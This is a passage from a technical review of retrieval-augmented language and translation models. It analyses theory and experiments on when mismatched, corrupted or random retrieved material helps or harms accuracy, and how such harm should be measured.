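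Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, give a more general result for tasks with two possible labels. For any classifier $f$, they prove that

$$R_Q(f)-R_Q^*\le\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\big(R_P(f)-R_P^*\big)$$

$R_Q(f)$ is the error rate of $f$ in the test domain, and $R_Q^*$ is the lowest possible error rate there. $R_P(f)$ and $R_P^*$ are the same quantities in the datastore's domain. $\varepsilon$ is an upper limit on the share of test inputs for which the datastore's labels are unreliable. For the other inputs, $\kappa$ is the minimum strength with which the datastore's labels favour the right answer, relative to labels from the test domain. $\lambda$ limits how much the mix of inputs differs between the two domains, and equals 1 if the mix is the same.

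A larger datastore can reduce the last term but not $\varepsilon$. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from the datastore can guarantee an excess error below $\varepsilon/2$. If the labels may be wrong for 10 percent of inputs, the guaranteed excess error can't be below 5 percentage points. The same leaflets could accompany a test set in which "tablet" means a pill or one in which it means a computer, and nothing in the leaflets shows which.

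A translation model trained on software manuals isn't bound by this limit, because it can also use what it learned in training. It benefits only if it does so when the datastore is wrong.

### A gate that closes with distance

Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, study how a system should choose between its language model and the retrieved neighbours. Their model takes the same weighted average as nearest-neighbour translation, but it predicts a single label for each query $x$, and the weight can change from query to query. The neighbours' probability for a label is the share of the $k$ nearest stored examples that have it. Biau and Boyer call the neighbours' weight, $\lambda(x)$, the gate. It is 0 when the prediction comes only from the language model and 1 when it comes only from the neighbours.

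To measure how well the neighbours fit the query, Biau and Boyer define a retrieval-trust weight:

$$w(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-\|x-u_j\|^2}$$

Here $\|x-u_j\|$ is the distance from the query to neighbour $j$. In the opening example, neighbours at 0.9 and 1.1 give a weight of 0.99, and neighbours at 3 and 4 give 0.009, so the weight keeps the information about overall distance that the kNN-MT formula discards.

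In the simplest version, the gate is either fully open or fully closed. It should use the neighbours only if

$$\ell_r(x)+\zeta\,(1-w(x))<\ell_{\text{LM}}(x)$$

where $\ell_r$ and $\ell_{\text{LM}}$ are the expected losses of the neighbours and the language model, and $\zeta$ sets the penalty for distance. Biau and Boyer prove that this rule minimizes the expected loss plus the penalty. The proof is short, since the gate compares two costs and picks the smaller one.

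Calculating the losses requires knowing the right word. In the earlier kNN-MT example, that word was "das". The translation model gave it a probability of 0.6 and the leaflets gave it 0.05, so the losses are 0.51 and 3.0, and the gate should stay closed at any distance. A system that knew both losses exactly wouldn't need the distance penalty to make the best prediction, but the penalty is useful when the system has to estimate them.

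As the datastore grows, the trust weight approaches $e^{-D^2}$, where $D$ is the query's distance from the region the datastore covers. A query two units outside that region gets a weight of about 0.02, however many examples the operator adds. The neighbours' shares approach the true probabilities if the datastore matches the test domain, the label probabilities change smoothly, and $k$ also grows, but more slowly than the datastore. The gate then almost always opens unless the language model's probabilities are already perfect.

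The trust weight can't reflect a changed rule. Biau and Boyer point out that it depends only on distance, so wrong labels in the datastore don't change it. A leaflet sentence that closely resembles a manual sentence gets a high weight even if its noun is wrong.

This also limits their measure of hallucination, which multiplies $w(x)$ by the probability the language model gives to labels other than the neighbours' most common one. If the most common label among close leaflet neighbours is *Tablette* and the model correctly gives a higher probability to *Tablet*, the measure counts the correct answer as a likely hallucination.

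Biau and Boyer tested the gate on 1,797 images of handwritten digits. In place of a language model, they used a simple classifier trained with 30 percent of its labels replaced at random. The classifier alone was 93.3 percent accurate, the neighbours alone 94.4 percent and the gated system 95.4 percent. The gated system classified about five more of the 540 test images correctly than the neighbours alone.

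Biau and Boyer then added noise to the test images, which moved them away from the stored ones without changing the correct labels. At one noise level, accuracy was 32 percent for the classifier, 39 percent for the neighbours and 44 percent for the gated system. As the noise increased, the average trust weight fell and the gate closed more often, as the theory predicts. But the noise also made the classifier worse, so the experiment doesn't test a capable model with an unsuitable datastore. They also don't explain how the gate estimated the losses for images whose labels should have been unavailable to it.

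### Copying as a missing variable

These models explain several observed results. Khandelwal and colleagues' mixed datastore did little harm because the nearest entries were still suitable. With a mismatched datastore, a fixed $\lambda$ greatly reduced performance because it stayed high even when the neighbours' loss was high. The models also predict that adding unsuitable examples reduces performance, as it did in Hoang and colleagues' translation system.

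In other cases, closer examples are more harmful, the opposite of what distance alone predicts. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages that the retriever ranked highest were the most distracting, and Lyu and colleagues found that models copied labels most from very similar examples. A changed rule can explain why a close example is wrong, but not why a model follows it more readily than a distant one.

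The largest omission is the effect of training with retrieved examples. When Levy and colleagues gave two parsers the most similar examples at test time, the one trained with similar examples did far worse on new structures than the one trained with random examples. Distance, noise and the datastore's rule were the same for both, so they can't explain the gap. Guo and colleagues' layer never trains with retrieved examples, and Biau and Boyer's gate is optimal by definition, so neither can learn to rely too much on copying.

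A gate can model such a habit if training sets $\lambda$ on matched data and the system keeps that value in other domains. In the "das" example, a $\lambda$ of 0.7, which suits leaflets, raises the loss from 0.51 to 1.54. Meta-k adjusts this weight for every word, but it also learned from matched data and did worse than the baseline on mismatched text. None of the proofs covers a gate learned in one domain and used in another.

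## How the failure is measured across domains

To measure how much a mismatched datastore harms a trained system, a sound experiment runs the same test inputs under at least four conditions: no retrieval, matched retrieval, mismatched retrieval and random items. Few of the studies described so far ran all four.

### Four conditions on the same inputs

Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, came close to measuring this failure with 300 questions from Polish entrance examinations for legal training. For each question, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to pick one of three answers and name the article of law that supported it. The table shows how often it named the right article.

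| Articles in the prompt | Correct citations (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0 |
| The right article | 70.3 |
| Random articles from the right act | 37.7 |
| Random articles from the whole collection | 25.3 |

The gain from the first row to the second is 23.3 points. Cengiz put the right article in by hand, so this is how much a perfect retriever would add. The two kinds of wrong article lowered the score below the baseline, by 9.3 points in the third row and 21.7 points in the fourth.

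Comparing random items with no retrieval shows how having any items in the prompt affects a model, whatever they contain. Comparing mismatched items with random ones shows whether resemblance to the input makes unsuitable items better or worse. Cengiz argues that plausible but wrong articles displace what the model knows, yet random articles hurt performance more than related ones. One reason is that the related articles were drawn from the right act and sometimes included the right article by chance, but that can explain at most about 7 of the 12.4 points between the two conditions. All the articles came from law, so a datastore from another field might produce different results.

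Unrelated passages can also raise a score. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested xRAG, a system that compresses a retrieved passage into a single vector for the language model. On TriviaQA, its F1 was 19.38 without a passage, 24.78 with a passage from another question and 29.88 with the passage retrieved for the question, so about half the gain didn't require the right passage. The unrelated passages didn't clearly change how often the output contained a correct answer (57.0 percent without a passage, 56.5 percent with an unrelated one). They probably raised F1 by making the answers shorter, since F1 penalizes extra words.

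The number of retrieved items should stay the same across conditions. *Found but Not Read* (2026) describes such a test on models that read documents as page images. The researchers replaced relevant pages with low-ranked ones but always supplied 16 pages, because changing the number would also have changed the input length.

Unless the model is also tested without retrieval, retrieval that has merely stopped helping can look like retrieval that does harm. The results for SmallCap on unfamiliar pictures and for the robot arm with another task's demonstrations lack this comparison, so they don't establish over-reliance.

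Researchers can get the no-retrieval score by switching retrieval off in a model trained with it, or by training a comparable model without it. Oh and colleagues found that these two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. They used questions about generated stories to test nine systems that compress earlier text into a memory. Erasing the memory made all nine worse, but even with the memory intact, four did worse than models trained without one.

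A model may depend partly on having a memory input, regardless of what it contains. On questions about scientific papers, erasing the memory lowered F1 from 19.98 to 6.82. When Oh and colleagues trained the same memory module on one constant input for every paper, F1 was 12.54. Over 40 percent of the drop could therefore come from losing an input the model had learned to rely on, even if that input contained no facts about the paper. Switching retrieval off shows whether a model depends on it, but an operator deciding whether to use retrieval needs the score of a model trained without it.

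### When retrieval pays on average

An operator rarely knows in advance which inputs the datastore will suit. Let $G$ be the gain on matched inputs, $H$ the harm on mismatched ones and $p$ the share of inputs that are matched. Retrieval raises the average score if

$$pG-(1-p)H>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{H}{G+H}$$

If matched retrieval helps as much as mismatched retrieval hurts, more than half the inputs must be matched for retrieval to improve average performance. If matched retrieval doesn't help and mismatched retrieval hurts, no share of matched inputs is high enough.

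This share can be calculated from the BLEU scores published by Hoang and colleagues and by Zheng and colleagues, though neither group calculated it. The nearest-neighbour results are for 32 neighbours.

| System | Gain | Harm | Matched share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation memory, English-German | 3.73 | 4.72 | 56% |
| The same, after training on sampled matches | 3.58 | 2.33 | 39% |
| Translation memory, English-French | 0.73 | 11.47 | 94% |
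| The same, after training on sampled matches | 0.58 | 6.66 | 92% |
| kNN-MT, medical text | 12.53 | 14.17 | 53% |
| The same, with Meta-k | 16.22 | 2.21 | 12% |
| kNN-MT, software text | 6.46 | 22.56 | 78% |
| The same, with Meta-k | 9.33 | 8.26 | 47% |

Sampled training recovered more BLEU points in French than in German, but the French share hardly changed because the gain remained so small. With two suggestions, the share is 91 percent across all seven French domains but falls to 78 percent without religious texts, where even matched suggestions did harm.

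The calculation assumes that every input is either fully matched or fully mismatched, but real inputs can fall anywhere between the two. It also treats the score of a mixture as the average of its parts, which is only roughly true of BLEU.

The table covers one kind of text that is sometimes paired with the wrong datastore, but a company more often has one datastore and receives several kinds of text. With a medical datastore, it would gain 12.53 points on medical sentences and lose 22.56 on software sentences, so at least 64 percent of its input would have to be medical for the gains to offset the losses. With a software datastore, at least 69 percent would have to be about software.

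### Domain labels and similarity scores

Comparing matched and mismatched domains is easy to set up and reflects operators' choice of which datastore to connect. But domain labels are a crude measure of similarity, because a datastore from the right domain may contain nothing close to a given sentence, and one from another domain may contain a near copy of it.

Plotting scores against the similarity of the closest retrieved item, as Malu and colleagues did for fine-tuned translation models, shows the change in more detail. The similarity at which the curve crosses the no-retrieval baseline could serve as a threshold for switching retrieval off. The baseline should also be plotted against similarity, because a rising curve can reflect easier inputs. Sentences with close matches in the datastore are often stock phrases, which a model translates well without retrieval.

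Similarity scores also don't measure whether a stored output is right for the new input, because a misleading sentence from a leaflet can score the same as a useful one from another manual.

Hoang and colleagues divided their results by domain and Malu and colleagues by similarity, so neither study can separate the effect of low similarity from that of unsuitable stored outputs. A better test would plot performance against similarity, with one curve for each domain's datastore. If the curves coincided, low similarity would explain the harm. If the curve for the mismatched domain were lower at the same similarity, the stored outputs themselves would be less suitable, as when a word needs a different translation.

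### Measuring copying

Researchers can tell from scores that mismatched retrieved examples hurt performance, but not that the model copied them. They have used three main measures of copying, and each can give misleading results.

| Measure | What it detects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Words that the output shares with retrieved items | The model might have produced the same words without retrieval, and they may be correct |
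| Attribution | Retrieved words that made an output word more likely | Influence isn't harm, and the result depends on which words serve as a comparison |
| Shuffled or false labels | Whether the output changes with the label attached to an example | The pairs are artificial, and in some tests a correct answer can look like a copy |

Word overlap is the easiest measure to calculate but the hardest to interpret, because a system can copy most when copying helps. Hoang and colleagues' system did this on German legal texts, where by this measure it copied more than twice as much of a matched memory as of a mismatched one.

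Shuffling labels gives stronger evidence of a causal effect than attribution does, because only the label changes. Attribution works on ordinary examples, so researchers can use it to check whether the same influence occurs in normal use.

A more direct measure of over-reliance would compare the model's outputs with and without retrieval. It would count only errors that retrieval introduced and whose wrong words came from a retrieved item. Yoran and colleagues made a similar count for question answering and found that random passages often caused errors without containing the wrong answer.

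### Corrupted documents

Several recent benchmarks use damaged documents instead of documents from another domain. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, turned each of 14,042 MMLU questions into a short reference article that states the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote twelve damaged versions of each article, using four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

- Factual corruption replaces the correct answer with a wrong one.
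- Contradiction adds a statement that another answer is correct.
- A numeric typo changes a figure but keeps the correct answer's label.
- Relevance poisoning adds a few sentences on another subject.

All 182,546 documents share one index, and a filter determines which versions the retriever can return, so the search method is the same in every condition. Five models answered 700 of the questions with five retrieved documents per question, and the prompt told them neither to trust nor to doubt the documents. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over severity levels. In the mixed condition, the retriever could return any version, and about 79 percent of what it returned was damaged.

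| Model | No retrieval | Correct articles | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

Yang and colleagues measure damage as the drop from the score with correct articles. By that measure, factual corruption hurts Llama most, lowering its score by 71.4 points, compared with 70.1 for Qwen. Measured from the no-retrieval baseline, Llama loses only 15.1 points and Qwen loses 53.2. Most of Llama's larger drop comes from losing answers it could give only because the correct articles contained them. Opus drops from 99.7 percent with correct articles to 89.2 percent with contradictory ones, but still scores higher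 than it does with no articles.

The correct articles also make the gain look unusually large, since they state the answers to the test. Ordinary retrieval is rarely so helpful.

Numeric typos and relevance poisoning did much less damage, and every model stayed above its no-retrieval baseline. Yang and colleagues interpret the relevance poisoning result as a sign that off-topic content is easier to discard than fluent misinformation. But the paper describes relevance poisoning both as replacing the content with uninformative filler and as adding sentences while keeping the answer. Only the second description fits the scores. Llama scored 94.0 percent with relevance poisoning and 42.3 percent without retrieval, so it must have found the answers in the articles. The result shows that models can ignore a few stray sentences in a useful document, but it doesn't show that they can ignore useless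 documents.

More severe damage to the text didn't always lower accuracy more. Sonnet's accuracy was 41.1 percent with moderate contradictions and about 56 percent with either subtle or obvious ones. The severity levels come from instructions to the model that wrote the damaged text, and nobody checked whether people would rank them the same way.

Corrupted text and text from another domain test different abilities. With corrupted text, the model has to reject a relevant document that gives a false answer. With text from another domain, it has to ignore a document that is accurate but irrelevant, such as a medicine leaflet retrieved when the model is translating a software manual. A model could be good at ignoring irrelevant documents and still rely on every relevant one, so it would pass the test with text from another domain and fail the one with corrupted text.

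The difference is smaller for a word like "tablet", because a model that copies *Tablette* into the manual makes the same kind of error as one that repeats a false answer. Even then, the rest of the leaflet shows that it is about medicine, whereas a well-written false article may contain no sign that it is false.

The mixed condition is another separate test because correct articles remain available. Suitable entries were also available in the mixed datastore that Khandelwal and colleagues used for translation.

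### Replacing passages at random

Muthyam varied retrieval quality more gradually. For 500 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each retrieved chunk of text had a 10, 20 or 30 percent chance of being replaced with a random one from the same collection. The table gives averages over four retrieval settings.

| Probability of replacement | Right source retrieved | F1 | F1 divided by retrieval rate |
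|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.711 | 0.548 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.639 | 0.485 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.561 | 0.442 | 0.79 |

Replacement removes useful text and adds useless text, and either change could lower F1. The last column, which isn't in the paper, suggests that losing the useful text mattered more. F1 fell almost proportionally as the system retrieved the right source less often, so distraction by the useless text would explain little of the drop.

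Muthyam didn't test the model without retrieval, so the scores show a shrinking gain but can't show whether retrieval ever made the answers worse than no retrieval. The prompt also told the model to use only the context and to reply "NOT_FOUND" if the answer was missing. The random chunks came from the same collection as the right ones, so the test doesn't represent another domain.

### From general to medical questions

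In *ReFilter*, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between domains more directly. They added a small filter to a language model and trained only the filter, using 150,000 general examples. They then tested the combined model on five sets of biomedical questions without further training. Wikipedia was the datastore throughout. The scores are average accuracies in percent.

| Model | No retrieval | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter |
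|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 29.88 | 30.87 | 32.29 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 59.24 | 60.11 | 61.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 47.82 | 48.33 | 51.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 68.02 | 69.05 | 70.01 |

Ordinary retrieval sometimes lowers scores in ways the averages don't show. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it reduced the smaller Qwen model's score from 39.36 to 36.06 percent, while ReFilter scored 39.12 percent.

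ReFilter was trained and the no-retrieval baseline was not, so part of ReFilter's lead may come from training. Training a filter on a constant input, as in Oh and colleagues' experiment, would show how much. The test also changed only the domain of the questions. The datastore was still Wikipedia, which has many medical articles.

The filter gives each retrieved token $j$ a weight $\gamma_j$ between 0 and 1, based on the token's representation $C_j$ and the language model's current state $h$. It then adds the weighted sum to that state:

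$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha\,\text{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_j \mu_j\gamma_jC_j\Big)$$

The weights $\mu_j$ depend only on a token's position, and $\alpha$ is a single number fixed after training. Chen and colleagues point out that the $\gamma_j$ don't have to add up to 1, so several tokens can count fully at once. The filter can favour some tokens over others, but lowering all the weights together when nothing fits has almost no effect, because LayerNorm rescales its input to a standard size. If every $\gamma_j$ falls to a tenth of its value, the sum does too, and LayerNorm restores it. The kNN-MT formula similarly discards the overall distance of the neighbours.

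In a further test, Chen and colleagues replaced one third or two thirds of the text retrieved for general questions with irrelevant medical text. ReFilter's performance fell less than that of the other methods. This test comes closer to a mismatched datastore, but some of the original text always remained. Replacing all of it would have shown what the filter does when it has nothing useful to select.

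### Choices that change the result

Retrieval looks worse when the baseline has already trained on the test domain, as Hoang and colleagues' had. In their companion study, retrieval improved a German system without such training by almost 10 BLEU points. If mismatched suggestions lowered that system's score by the same 4.72 points, 32 percent of suggestions would have to match the domain for retrieval to break even, instead of 56 percent.

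Test items that resemble the training data have a similar effect, even when they are formally held out. The French religious texts are probably an example. In Cengiz's study, the model answered 92.7 percent of the examination questions correctly without retrieval and 94.3 percent when given the right article, so we can learn almost nothing about retrieval from the multiple-choice scores. The examinations and their answer keys are public, and the model may have seen them in training. Naming the article was harder, so retrieval could noticeably raise or lower the citation scores.

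Overlap between the datastore and the test set inflates the measured gain from retrieval, as it did for RETRO on Wikipedia articles. Removing near-duplicates before measuring gives a fairer estimate of what a new user would gain.

Instructions also affect the results. Fasolino told the model to answer only from the context, and it abstained every time the passages were off-topic. But letting a model use other knowledge doesn't always bring its accuracy back to the level it reaches without retrieval. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters answered 19.5 percent of 200 questions correctly without retrieval, 12.0 percent when told to answer from the context, and 12.5 percent when told to use the context only if it helped. The strict instruction therefore can't explain all the harm that the retrieved text did to this model's accuracy.

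The scoring must also suit the purpose of the test. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) told models to reply "unanswerable" when the retrieved passages lacked the answer, and counted only that reply as accurate. On TriviaQA, Mistral gave the true answer from memory to 10.5 percent of such questions, which lowered its accuracy. A test of over-reliance would count those answers as successes.
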